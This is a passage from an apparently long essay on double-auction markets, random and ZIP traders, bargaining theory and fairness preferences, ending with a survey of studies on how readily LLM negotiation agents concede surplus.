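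This reply applies only when the person setting the limit knows the value and sets a separate limit for each unit, so it does not show that double auctions in general prevent losses. A rule that traders cannot spend more than they have is a much weaker limit. Ladley describes a simulated asset market by Duffy and Ünver in which near-random traders had money accounts instead of values, and the only restriction was that their balances could not fall below zero. Prices rose above what the asset was worth and then crashed. But Duffy and Ünver had designed those traders to reproduce the bubbles seen in human experiments, so the lack of value-based limits was not the only cause.

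It makes little difference to efficiency whether traders themselves or the market's rules prevent losses. A seller willing to accept 4 for a unit that costs 5 does no harm if a minimum price of 5 stops the deal. The objection matters more for prices, because many different prices remain possible even when losses are banned.

### Lopsided supply and demand

In the eight-trader market, random (ZI-C) traders' prices average exactly the competitive price of 6.50 if the lowest possible bid is 0 and the highest possible ask is 13. Buyers and sellers then have the same influence on the price, because the market's values and costs are symmetric around 6.50. For example, one buyer's value is 3.50 above that price and one seller's cost is 3.50 below it.

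*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that whether random traders reach the competitive price depends on the symmetry of supply and demand. When supply and demand have different shapes, the traders' average price can be far from the competitive price, and probability theory predicts the size of the error. Cliff and Bruten concluded that the apparent success of random traders was an artefact of the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen.

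An extreme case shows why. In a market like Smith's with identical buyers and identical sellers, suppose every buyer has a value of 10, every seller has a cost of 4, and there are more sellers than buyers. The competitive price is 4, but random sellers don't lower their asks when they fail to trade. If one buyer and one seller make random offers and the bid is at least as high as the ask, the price averages 8 when the bid came first and 6 when the ask came first. The overall average is 7, halfway between cost and value.

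With many sellers, the lowest of their random asks is often well below 7, which brings the price down. But no ZI-C seller accepts less than 4, and most trades happen above 4, so the average price is above 4. In Smith's markets of this kind, human traders did bring prices to the competitive level.

The larger market that Brewer and colleagues simulated is less extreme. The six buyers who should trade have values of 140, 125, 110, 95, 80 and 65, and the six sellers who should trade have costs of 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. The competitive price is between 55 and 60. Most of these buyers' values are far above this range, while no seller's cost is far below it, so trades can occur much further above the competitive price than below it.

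Random traders' prices averaged 67.0, above the competitive range. At 57.50, the middle of that range, buyers would get 270 of the total surplus of 360 and sellers would get 90. Six trades at 67 would create the same total surplus, but sellers would get 147. The average price of the last trade in each period was also outside the range, slightly below it at 52.6.

Cliff and Bruten then looked for the smallest improvement that would fix the problem. Each of their "zero-intelligence-plus" (ZIP) traders aims for a profit margin, above cost for sellers and below value for buyers, and adjusts it as it watches the market. A ZIP seller raises its margin when it sees a trade at a higher price than it would have asked, and lowers it when other sellers are trading at lower prices. If the left-out sellers in the extreme case were ZIP traders, they would lower their asking prices, and the market price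 would fall towards 4.

In markets like Smith's, ZIP traders' prices were much closer to human prices than those of the random ZI-C traders. ZIP traders need very little intelligence for this, and Cliff's *ZIP60* reports that they even outperformed people in experiments where both traded in the same market. But unlike ZI-C traders, they must react to other traders' prices and adjust their own in the direction of more profit. The evidence that self-interest matters is therefore stronger for prices than for efficiency, although self-interest here is only a rule for adjusting a profit margin.

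### When new traders replace those who leave

When traders act at random, the range of prices narrows within a period because traders with extreme values and costs leave the market. To test whether prices settle for the same reason when people trade, Brewer and colleagues designed a market that never runs out of traders with extreme values and costs.

Sixteen students at the California Institute of Technology took part in each of three sessions, which lasted two to three hours. Each student's screen had a private section, where the experimenter offered to buy or sell units at fixed prices. These offers served as the value and cost cards. When a buyer used an offer worth 140, the software immediately passed it on to another buyer, so total supply and demand stayed the same however many trades the students made. The students didn't know this, and had been told only that new offers could appear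 at any time.

The experimenters occasionally changed the values and costs without announcing it. The table shows the average price in the first 100 trades after the start or after a change, the average in the last batch of trades, and the average price among simulated ZI-C traders with the same values and costs. The competitive range comes from the values and costs on offer at any one moment.

| Session | Competitive range | Humans, first 100 trades | Humans, last batch | ZI-C traders |
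|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55–60 | 81.2 | 63.4 | 78.3 |
| 2 | 55–60 | 85.1 | 75.9 | 95.0 |
| 2, after a change | 180–185 | 159.5 | 172.5 | 169.6 |
| 3 | 80–85 | 114.3 | 104.2 | 118.2 |
| 3, after a change | 205–210 | 183.9 | 197.4 | 193.5 |

The random traders' prices never settled. Every trade was a new draw from the same distribution, so the variance was as high after a million trades as at the start. Human prices moved towards the competitive range in every row and became steadier. In the first session, their variance fell from 85.5 in the first 100 trades to 6.5 in the last 93. Something other than the departure of extreme traders must have brought the human prices together.

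But the human prices did not reach the competitive range in any of the five cases. In the second session, the last batch was still about 16 above it. This helps explain why Rasooly (2022), in *Competitive equilibrium and the double auction*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion to Brewer and colleagues, who say that human markets can do without the Marshallian path. Rasooly ran double auctions with people in which the distribution of values stayed constant, and found that prices could be far from competitive. Prices were closer to the prediction when traders could leave without being replaced, so Rasooly considers the Marshallian path crucial.

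Rasooly's test relies on the fact that the competitive price can stay the same even when a trader's value changes a lot. If the buyer with value 10 in the eight-trader market suddenly values the unit at 100, the competitive price is still between 6 and 7, because that range depends on the traders who are close to being left out, and this buyer is not one of them. In Rasooly's markets with constant values, real traders did not always ignore such a change.

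The first two sessions in the table happen to allow the same comparison. Sellers' costs were identical, but the six highest buyer values ranged from 65 to 140 in one session and from 75 to 200 in the other. The competitive range was 55 to 60 in both, but the final human price was 63.4 with the lower values and 75.9 with the higher ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because there was only one session of each kind, with different students, but it agrees with Rasooly's result.

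The two studies are therefore compatible. When new traders keep replacing those who leave, people can still settle on a fairly steady price, but it may not be the price at which standing supply equals standing demand. Markets seem more likely to reach that price if buyers with high values leave once they have bought, because the remaining sellers then have to deal with buyers who can't pay as much.

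Brewer and colleagues propose a different benchmark, which counts each unit every time it appears. High-value units trade quickly and soon reappear with another buyer, so they make up a larger share of demand over an hour than at any one moment. Counting them this way raises the competitive price in the first two sessions, and the human prices fit it well. But this benchmark can only be calculated afterwards, from trades that the students themselves chose to make. The random traders' prices also fit their own version of it, averaging 78.3 against a benchmark of 80 in the first case and 95.0 against 90 in the second, so a good fit does not show that anyone discovered the price.

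*Attainment of Equilibrium*, by Collins, James and colleagues, varied the order of trade directly. Sellers posted prices, and buyers queued either in order of value or at random. The market reached the competitive equilibrium more easily when the buyers with the highest values went first. Shops don't usually sort their customers this way, so a market with posted prices may lack the helpful ordering that a double auction provides automatically.

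### Efficient trading at scattered prices

Whether random traders' prices "converge" depends partly on whether one compares prices within a period or across periods. Gode and Sunder looked at single periods, in which late prices are usually closer to the competitive price than early ones. The prices of Smith's human traders also got closer from one period to the next. ZI-C traders remember nothing, so their first trade in the second period is as unpredictable as their first trade in the first.

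Gjerstad and Shachat compare this with a grain exchange where the first buyer of the day pays 624 dollars for a contract, the next pays 371 and the one after that pays 736. If the last buyer happens to pay 514, about the price at which supply equals demand, few people would say the market had found the competitive price, especially if the same thing happened again the next day.

In a typical period, the standard deviation of trade prices was 8.53 for ZI-C traders and 1.70 for experienced human traders. A third group was programs that used the offers and trades they had seen to estimate how likely each possible offer was to succeed, then chose the one with the highest expected profit. Their standard deviation was 1.74, so simple learning in pursuit of profit was enough to make prices about as steady as they were among experienced human traders.

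People may trade more like the random programs before they gain experience. Ladley reports that Cason and Friedman compared three models and found that random traders predicted the order of trades and the results of inexperienced groups well, but that none of the models explained prices adequately.

Price ceilings give similar evidence. In theory, a ceiling above the competitive price should change nothing, but in laboratory markets it does. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, reproduced many of these effects with random traders. With a ceiling of 8 in the eight-trader market, the random asks of the seller with cost 3 would average 5.50, down from 8 without the ceiling, so prices would fall even though the ceiling is above the competitive range of 6 to 7. Among people, the effect disappears if the ceiling is imposed after prices have settled, because sellers then have a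 better guide than the ceiling to what they can get.

*Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026) also relies on repetition. It proves that when a double auction is held repeatedly, its prices and allocations keep returning close to a competitive equilibrium "with transfers", meaning one that would hold after some redistribution of money among the traders. So even where repetition leads to a competitive price, that price may differ from the one the traders' original holdings would have produced.

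Sunder now says that simulations with simple traders show some market outcomes to be robust to the traders' intelligence and others to be sensitive to it. Efficiency is largely robust, as long as something prevents losses and traders get more than one chance to agree. Price is more sensitive. In the lopsided market with a competitive range of 55 to 60, random traders realised the whole surplus of 360 in one simulated period, but their prices across all periods had a standard deviation of 23, so a newcomer who saw one trade would have learned very little about the competitive price.

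## In theory, does conceding help or harm the price?

We can learn little from random traders about a market where everyone always concedes, but we can assume a fixed rule for how traders quote and work out which trades follow. Universal concession gives the best possible result in some markets but scatters prices and wastes surplus in others, depending on the trading rules and on which side of the market concedes.

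### Five ways to quote in one market

In the eight-trader market, the buyers' values are 10, 8, 6 and 4, and the sellers' costs are 3, 5, 7 and 9. A trader concedes as much as it can without risking a loss by quoting its reservation price, which is a buyer's value or a seller's cost. To hold out for a gain of 2, a buyer bids 2 below its value and a seller asks 2 above its cost.

The first four rows of the table are call markets, where all trades happen at a single price. The price column gives the range of prices at which quoted demand equals quoted supply, and the gains are calculated at the middle of that range. The last row is a continuous double auction in which traders arrive one at a time.

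| How traders quote | Units traded | Price | Surplus | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market, everyone quotes the reservation price | 2 | 6 to 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Call market, everyone holds out for 2 | 1 | 6 to 7 | 7 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Call market, only sellers hold out for 2 | 2 | 7 to 8 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Call market, buyers bid 3 above value | 3 | 7 to 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
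| Continuous auction, everyone quotes the reservation price | 3 | 7, 3 and 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

When everyone holds out for 2, the highest bid of 8 still exceeds the lowest ask of 5. But the second bid is now 6, below the second ask of 7, so the market loses a trade worth 3. The price stays the same because the two sides hold out equally. Both trades still happen as long as nobody holds out for more than 1.50, because the second pair has a surplus of 3 to share.

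If only the sellers hold out, both trades still happen, but the price rises above the competitive range. One could equally say that the buyers concede too much, since they quote their full values to sellers who don't concede in return. This costs the buyers 2 in total but doesn't reduce the market's total gains from trade.

Buyers who bid above their values do more than concede, because they risk a loss. The buyer with value 6 bids 9 and buys from the seller with cost 7, which reduces the total gains from trade by 1. At a price of 8, the buyer with value 10 gains 2, the buyer with value 8 breaks even and the buyer with value 6 loses 2. The market is still 90% efficient, but the buyers as a group gain nothing.

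In the continuous auction, the seller with cost 7 arrives first and asks 7, which the buyer with value 10 accepts. The seller with cost 3 then asks 3, and the buyer with value 4 accepts. The seller with cost 5 then asks 5, and the buyer with value 8 accepts. The traders are as honest as in the first row, but the seller with cost 7 and the buyer with value 4 traded when they should not have, and each trade had a different price.

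The sellers gain nothing because each quoted first and so set the price. If the buyer had quoted first in each pair, the prices would have been 10, 4 and 8, and the buyers would have gained nothing. In the call market, the seller with cost 3 can ask for 3 and still receive 6.50.

Some stubbornness would produce the competitive outcome in the continuous auction. Suppose the traders arrive in the same order but refuse any price worse than 6.50, unless their value or cost prevents them from offering 6.50. The buyer with value 10 turns down the ask of 7 and bids 6.50, which the seller with cost 3 accepts. The buyer with value 4 can only bid 4. The seller with cost 5 ignores that bid and asks 6.50, and the buyer with value 8 accepts. Both trades happen at the competitive price, and the market realises the full surplus of 10.

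Holding out therefore loses trades in a call market but can prevent the wrong trades in a continuous one. However, these traders must already know that 6.50 is about the right price. Smith's human traders learned roughly what price to hold out for by watching what others got and wanting the same.

### Two strangers and one item

In those examples, the traders' habits were fixed in advance. Game theorists instead ask how traders would quote prices if each wanted the largest gain. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) studied the smallest case in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, where one buyer and one seller each submit a sealed offer.

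In a simple version of their game, the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* can each be any number from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Each trader knows only its own number. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the price halfway between the two.

If both quote honestly, they trade whenever *v* is greater than *c* and realise all the possible gains. But an honest buyer could do better by bidding less, because the price falls by half of any cut in the bid. The risk is that the bid falls below the ask and there is no deal. The two considerations balance at these offers:

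bid = 2v/3 + 1/12

ask = 2c/3 + 1/4

The first formula gives the buyer's best bid when the seller follows the second, which spreads the asks evenly upwards from 1/4. A slightly higher bid wins a few more trades, each worth *v* minus the bid, but it also raises the price by half the increase in every trade the buyer would have made anyway. These effects cancel when *v* − bid = (bid − 1/4)/2, which rearranges to the first formula. The same reasoning gives the seller's formula. Neither trader can gain by changing strategy alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

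For example, a buyer with value 0.80 bids about 0.62 and a seller with cost 0.50 asks about 0.58, so they trade at 0.60. If the buyer's value is 0.70 instead, the buyer bids 0.55 and they don't trade, although a trade would have created a surplus of 0.20.

In general, the two trade only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they still realise 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%. In one of the game's other equilibria, both sides insist on a price of exactly 0.50 and realise only 75% of the gains.

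The same game shows what happens when one or both traders are more accommodating. In the third row below, the seller always asks its cost, and the buyer exploits this with its best reply, bidding two-thirds of its value. In the last row, each trader values a dollar gained by the other at half a dollar of its own.

| Traders | When they trade | Share of possible gains | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
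|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | v is at least c | 100% | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Both self-interested | v is at least c + 0.25 | 84% | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| Honest seller, self-interested buyer | v is at least 1.5 × c | 89% | 0.111 | 0.037 |
| Both half-altruistic | v is at least c + 0.10 | 97% | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The honest seller raises the total gains from trade but keeps only a quarter of them, earning about half as much as a self-interested seller would. Both traders do better when both are honest than when both are self-interested, but if one is honest, the other has a reason to shade their offer. Accommodation in a pair therefore raises the total, but a trader who offers it alone risks earning less.

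Could better trading rules get self-interested traders to realise all the gains? Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that they generally cannot. Their theorem covers one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and whose possible values overlap, so that nobody knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile. If the two traders act in their own interest, no rules can meet all of these conditions:

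- They trade whenever the buyer's value is above the seller's cost, and never when it is below.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

A subsidy would help by removing the incentive to lie. Suppose the buyer pays the seller's reported cost and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Neither can then improve their own price by lying, so both do best by reporting honestly. But with a value of 0.80 and a cost of 0.50, the buyer pays 0.50 and the seller receives 0.80, so somebody else has to supply the other 0.30, which is the entire surplus.

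It also matters whether the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs. If everybody knows that the buyer's value is at least 0.60 and the seller's cost is at most 0.40, a fixed price of 0.50 always produces a deal. When the ranges overlap, self-interest prevents some worthwhile deals. Two traders who quote honestly out of habit need no subsidy or clever rules, since splitting the difference between their quotes already produces every worthwhile deal.

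### What changes with more traders

The inefficiency caused by self-interested trading falls quickly as a market grows. *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) shows that in any equilibrium of a call market with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, traders misreport their values or costs by an amount at most proportional to 1/*m*, and the resulting inefficiency is at most proportional to 1/*m*². With ten times as many traders, the limit on misreporting falls to a tenth and the limit on inefficiency to a hundredth.

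Traders shade less in a large market because a quote can move the price only if it is close to the margin between those who trade and those who don't. With more traders, any one quote is less likely to be that close, but shading still risks losing a profitable trade. Inefficiency falls faster than shading because shading prevents only trades with a small surplus. As shading shrinks, the market loses a smaller share of its trades, and each lost trade is worth less.

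Trading rules can also remove one side's reward for holding out. *The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) studies a call market that sets the price at the top of the range where supply meets demand. In the eight-trader market, that price is 7. If the seller with cost 5 asks for anything up to 7, the price is still 7, and if it asks for more, the seller with cost 7 gets the sale instead. Sellers therefore gain nothing by asking for more than their cost. Buyers still have a reason to bid below their value, because the buyer with value 8 can lower the price to 6.50 by bidding 6.50.

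In a large call market, then, self-interested traders quote almost what fully accommodating ones would, so it hardly matters which kind a market has. But this depends on traders noticing that holding out no longer raises their profit. A fixed habit does not shrink as the market grows. If there were a thousand copies of each of the eight traders and every seller still added 2 to its cost, the price would still be between 7 and 8. Likewise, buyers who concede by always bidding 3 above value will overpay in a market of any size.

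The mathematics is also much less complete for continuous auctions. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt noted that traders in Smith's auction have so many possible strategies that nobody had fully analyzed it with game theory. They instead studied what happens in simpler markets when traders care about fairness.

### Fair-minded traders in a crowd

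Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain why people reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game but accept very unequal prices in markets. One of their main pieces of evidence was an experiment that Alvin Roth and three co-authors published in 1991. Nine players each offered a share of a fixed sum to a tenth player, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. If the tenth player accepted, the player who made that offer kept the rest, and the other eight got nothing. This is like nine sellers competing for one customer.

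Roth and his colleagues ran the experiment in the United States, Slovenia, Israel and Japan. In all four, the tenth player was getting nearly the whole sum after five or six rounds. Yet when subjects in the same countries played the ultimatum game, 70% of offers in the final round were between 40% and 50% of the sum.

To account for both results, Fehr and Schmidt assume that some people dislike inequality between themselves and others. A player with a payoff of *x* has this utility:

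U = x − e × (average amount by which others are ahead) − g × (average amount by which others are behind)

Each average covers all the other players, with zero for anyone who is not ahead in one average or not behind in the other. The number *e* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *g* how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *g* is no larger than *e* and is between 0 and 1, so nobody would throw away a dollar just to reduce their own lead. A selfish player has *e* and *g* equal to zero.

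In the ultimatum game, such a player rejects any share below *e*/(1 + 2*e*), which is 30% if *e* is 0.75. Rejection leaves both players equal, with nothing, and even a selfish proposer has to take this threat into account.

With nine proposers the threat disappears. Suppose the best offer so far is 60% of the sum, and one of the losing proposers strongly dislikes inequality, with *e* at 2 and *g* at 0.5. Getting nothing gives this player a utility of −0.22. If the player offered slightly more than 60%, they would keep almost 40% and have a utility of about 0.18. There will be inequality in either case, so the player prefers to gain from it. The same reasoning applies at any offer below 100%, however much the players dislike inequality, so in equilibrium the tenth player gets everything.

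Fehr and Schmidt describe an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere on competition between people who can only accept or reject an offer. One player offered a share, and several responders each set the lowest share they would accept. By the fifth round, 71% of responders were willing to accept nothing, and the average offer had fallen to 15%.

The model nearly always has an equilibrium in which the responders accept zero. But if all of them dislike being behind, there can also be equilibria in which they all reject low offers. With *e* at 1 and *g* at 0.5 for everyone, two responders can sustain a share of up to 29%, and nine can sustain up to 14%. If even one responder does not mind being behind, the only equilibrium share is zero, because the others cannot stop that responder from accepting.

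A single selfish trader has this much power because only one deal can be made. In a market with many units, one selfish seller soon runs out of stock, and the fair-minded sellers still have customers. The result therefore does not imply that a few selfish traders can bring a large market to the competitive price.

Fairness is also different from accommodation. A fair-minded trader refuses a deal that gives it too little, while an accommodating one accepts. Such concessions move the price toward the competitive level when they come from the crowded side of the market, and away from it when they come from the other side. In the earlier market with identical buyers and too many identical sellers, the competitive price is the sellers' cost of 4. A seller who readily cuts its ask brings the price closer to 4, whatever its motive, but a buyer who generously pays 7 keeps the price up.

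Fehr and Schmidt also imagined a version of the nine-proposer game in which fairness would affect the outcome despite competition. The tenth player can choose any of the offers, but the chosen proposer can then withdraw, leaving everyone with nothing. A proposer who hates being far behind might withdraw a very generous offer, so the tenth player may prefer an even split that is less likely to be withdrawn. Purely altruistic proposers would never withdraw, and the outcome would be the same as with selfish ones. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that competition makes fairness irrelevant only if none of the competing players can punish the other side by destroying some of the surplus.

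### Altruists who trade as if selfish

A more general result covers whole economies with many goods and many kinds of concern for others, including altruism and envy. In *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2009) showed that people who care about others buy exactly what selfish people would only if their preferences are separable. Preferences are separable when how people rank the things they could consume themselves does not depend on what others have or could afford.

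People have separable preferences if other people's well-being affects how happy they are but not which goods they prefer for themselves. For example, someone might add half of everybody else's well-being to their own and still have the same preference between apples and pears. If everyone has separable preferences and always prefers more for themselves to less, the economy has the same equilibrium prices and allocations as one with selfish people. Dufwenberg and colleagues add that no one could then identify the altruists by observing the market.

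The theorem assumes that traders take prices as given. If the price in the eight-trader market is 6.50 and a half-altruistic buyer with value 10 cannot change it, the buyer buys at 6.50. When the same buyer haggles alone with the seller whose cost is 3, the buyer still gains from a lower price, but each dollar saved is worth only 50 cents to the buyer because the seller loses it. The buyer will therefore take less risk of losing the trade to get a lower price. This is why the half-altruistic pair in the sealed-offer game missed fewer trades than the self-interested pair.

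The theorem shows that unselfish motives don't change the price in a large market, because the altruists it describes still choose the best deal available. A buyer who pays 8 when another seller is asking 6, whether out of kindness or carelessness, does not behave this way. The theorem doesn't cover markets full of such buyers, where the price depends on how far they search among the offers.

The result also doesn't mean that altruists will be satisfied with the market's outcome. *Social Preferences and Competition* (Schmidt, 2009) gives the example of rich people who would all be happier if the poor had more. A gift from one of them would barely help the poor as a group, so none gives, although all would prefer that everyone gave. Allocative efficiency counts only each trader's own gain, so it can be 100% in such a market even though everyone there would welcome some redistribution.

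### Where concern for others does move prices

Separability fails most clearly when a purchase affects someone outside the deal. *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?* reports an experiment with two versions of a good, one of which was cheaper to produce but harmed a third party. About 45% of the units traded were the harmless version, a share that stayed stable over time, whereas selfish traders would have traded only the cheaper one. The harmless version sold for more, but the price difference was smaller than the cost difference, so buyers and sellers shared the expense of avoiding harm.

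Schmidt argues that separability is also unlikely when people invest under uncertainty. An investor who hates falling behind the neighbours may buy a large house because they all have, even while expecting to lose money on it. If house prices rise, the investor keeps pace, and if they fall, the neighbours lose money too. One person's demand then depends on what others own, and the same market can have several equilibrium prices.

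Schmidt's other condition is that contracts must be complete, meaning they specify everything that matters about the good. The price in a complete contract only divides the surplus. But an employment contract cannot specify how hard someone will try, so the wage may also affect the size of the surplus.

Schmidt gives a simple model of this. Suppose a worker will accept a wage of 4 and brings in revenue of 10 at the minimum effort the contract can enforce. A firm that pays 4 makes a profit of 6. Each extra unit of effort adds 4 to revenue, and *z* extra units cost the worker *z*²/2. The worker dislikes inequality enough to choose the effort that makes the two sides' gains equal, provided the wage is high enough. The firm then does best by paying 19. The worker puts in 4 extra units, revenue rises to 26 and the firm makes 7. The worker also gains 7, which is the wage minus the 8 that the extra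 effort costs and the 4 they would have accepted.

By paying almost five times the competitive wage, the firm raises its own profit from 6 to 7 and the total surplus from 6 to 14. This works only if extra effort is productive enough and the worker reciprocates. With a selfish worker, the firm would pay 19 and lose 9.

In laboratory markets of this kind, buyers keep paying well above the lowest price that sellers would accept. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) concludes that reciprocity may permanently keep a competitive market away from the competitive outcome. Unlike the sellers in Smith's auctions, sellers in these markets can respond to a generous price with better work, so a buyer who concedes may get something in return.

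## How accommodating are AI negotiators?

The effect of concessions on a market depends on who concedes, how far, and under which rules. Many AI agents concede easily, but their behavior varies with role, prompt and model. In several studies, sellers concede while buyers hold firm. The same model may leave the whole surplus to the buyer with one prompt and most of it to the seller with another. The stronger models of 2026 take more than half of the surplus when they bargain with a simulated opponent.

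### Four ways to measure concession

Suppose a buyer will pay at most $235,000 for a house, and the seller will accept no less than $225,000. The $10,000 difference is the surplus. Researchers can look at each side's opening offer, how far and how soon it moves from that offer, how the final price divides the surplus, and how each side's share compares with what a rational bargainer would get.

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used this house to compare people with four small OpenAI models. Each model negotiated with a copy of itself 100 times in ordinary language. The human results came from an earlier experiment with the same house.

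| Negotiators | Median price | Buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | 230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 228,500 | 65% |
| o4-mini | 226,300 | 87% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 225,000 | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225,000 | 100% |

The sellers gave way. With three of the models, they often revealed their minimum price early, although they were instructed not to. In Chatterjee and Samuelson's game, a seller this honest earns about half as much as a self-interested one. The buyers bargained hard, staying close to 225,000. They may not have arrived at that price themselves, because the buyer prompts published with the paper give 225,000 as the target.

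To measure timing, Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(ax − c)

The tanh function gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. The number *b* is half the total distance the negotiator moves, and *a* sets how abruptly it moves. The steep part lasts about 1.32/|a| turns. The rigidity index is the share of the negotiation, which lasts *T* turns, that falls outside the steep part:

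rigidity = 1 − 1.32 / (|a| × T)

If *a* is 0.8 and the negotiation takes six turns, the steep part lasts 1.65 turns and the index is about 0.73. Human sellers scored 0.72, so they made most of their concessions in a short burst. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.008 as a buyer, so it conceded at a steady pace.

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.74 as a seller, slightly more rigid than people. But the index measures when a negotiator concedes, not how much. GPT-4o-mini still sold the house for its minimum price, while GPT-4.1-mini, a flexible buyer, paid the lowest price possible.

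The data on opening offers are less reliable than the data on final prices. Shah and colleagues report that model buyers "anchored" at 225,000 and describe the anchor as the opening offer, but in their formula it is *d*, the middle of the curve. The human buyers' median anchor was 230,500 and the human sellers' was 229,500. These can hardly be opening offers, since a buyer who opens above the seller's price has nothing to haggle about.

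### Prompts and opening prices

Shah and colleagues also wrote six scenarios that put one or both sides in a strong position (good alternatives and no hurry) or a weak one. They ran each scenario with and without a description of the house and recent sales nearby. Without the description, GPT-4.1-mini's median price was 225,000 in all six. With it, the median was between 230,000 and 233,800, so the seller got at least half of the surplus. Also with the description, GPT-4o-mini's median was 225,000 in every scenario, and GPT-4.1-nano's was at or near 235,000.

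Which side was in the stronger position made little consistent difference. The description of the house can't fully explain the results either, because the first experiment also included one and GPT-4.1-mini still sold at 225,000. Small changes in wording reversed the result, so it would be wrong to call this model generous to buyers or to sellers.

The first price in a negotiation can also pull the final price towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) had models negotiate to buy a camera, one of the bargaining tasks in a set called AgoraBench.

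| Buyer | Seller opens at 550 | Seller opens at 520 | Buyer offers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 444.60 | 432.10 | 422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 470.20 | 455.40 | 434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 481.40 | 476.00 | 485.60 |

All three buyers paid more on average when the seller opened higher. Two of them did best when they made the first offer, but Gemini 1.5 Flash did worst when it went first. These models have long been superseded. People are prone to anchoring too, so the table doesn't show a weakness specific to AI.

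Some small models don't concede in any recognisable pattern. In one of Oh and colleagues' examples, a GPT-4o-mini buyer offered $480, cut its offer to $475 and then $450, and later went back to $480 and agreed. Human bargainers usually move only towards the other side's offer.

### Offers designed to be accepted

An agent can make many concessions without its group doing worse than a group of people. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a three-player game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Each player starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has private values for the other colours, from 10 cents to a dollar. The players take turns proposing to swap chips of one colour for chips of another, and the game ends after nine proposals.

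The researchers recruited 216 people and paid them according to their gains. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a set of Bayesian programs play from the same starting positions. The Bayesian programs estimate the other players' values from their responses and propose the trade with the highest expected gain. Each kind of player played only with others of the same kind.

In the version with three colours, GPT-4o realised 62% of the maximum surplus and people realised 59%, but they traded very differently. People tended to propose swaps of roughly equal numbers of chips. The language models often proposed trades that earned them little or even lost them money, sometimes offering as many as five chips for one, and the other models usually accepted these offers.

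An agent this ready to trade may swap its chips early and be unable to take a better offer later. In one of the paper's examples, a player gives up nine red chips for a gain of 1.80 dollars. The next proposal would have brought 2.00 dollars for ten red chips, but the player has only one left.

The Bayesian programs asked for more than they gave and their proposals were often rejected, yet they realised 74% to 80% of the maximum. They also accept every offer that gains them anything, so their results don't show that tougher bargaining raises the total.

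The experiment never mixed the groups, so it can't show how much GPT-4o would lose to a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro did considerably worse than people, with 42% to 45% of the maximum. Both language models date from May 2024.

### Sellers who know what buyers want

A negotiator that knows the other side's priorities should be able to give up things it cares little about in exchange for things it values. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents do this when they negotiate the sale of a car. Each deal had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, model, interior and warranty, and the researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. In some negotiations, one or both agents got a ranked list of the other's priorities.

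They scored each deal from 0 (the worst an agent could accept) to 1 (its ideal). When neither side had a list, buyers averaged 0.65 and sellers 0.45. When only the seller had one, the buyer's score rose to 0.72 and the seller's fell to 0.40. The seller's loss is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but the scores don't show the gain a seller should get from such useful information.

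The agents did understand the lists. The reasoning they wrote before each offer showed that, by the middle of a negotiation, the informed buyers had usually identified the seller's main priorities correctly. The sellers then moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, while the buyers moved theirs away from what they thought the seller wanted.

When the two sides preferred different options for a feature such as the interior or the warranty, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior didn't get a noticeably higher price in return. The final price depended strongly on the first price anyone named, as in the camera negotiations, but only weakly on how much either side cared about price.

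Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan an exchange before each offer, naming one thing to concede and one to demand. The deals were no more efficient, and the failure rate among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%. The main experiments used Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba, and the researchers repeated them with DeepSeek-R1, so this kind of accommodation is not limited to very small models.

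### Comparison with a rational bargainer

An equal split can be a concession if one side is in a much stronger position. To detect this, researchers need a benchmark that accounts for bargaining strength.

Liang and Xu (2026) used a model of a supply chain in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether average demand will be 80 units or 40. They negotiate the quantity and the total payment. If demand is high, an order of 80 units creates an expected surplus of about 2,160, and the payment determines how the two sides split it. The prompts also state each side's patience, which is the share of its payoff it keeps after each round of delay (90% for a patience of 0.9 and 40% for 0.4).

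The benchmark is an equilibrium in which both sides update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the more patient side gets nearly everything. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, each playing against itself, came much closer to an even split:

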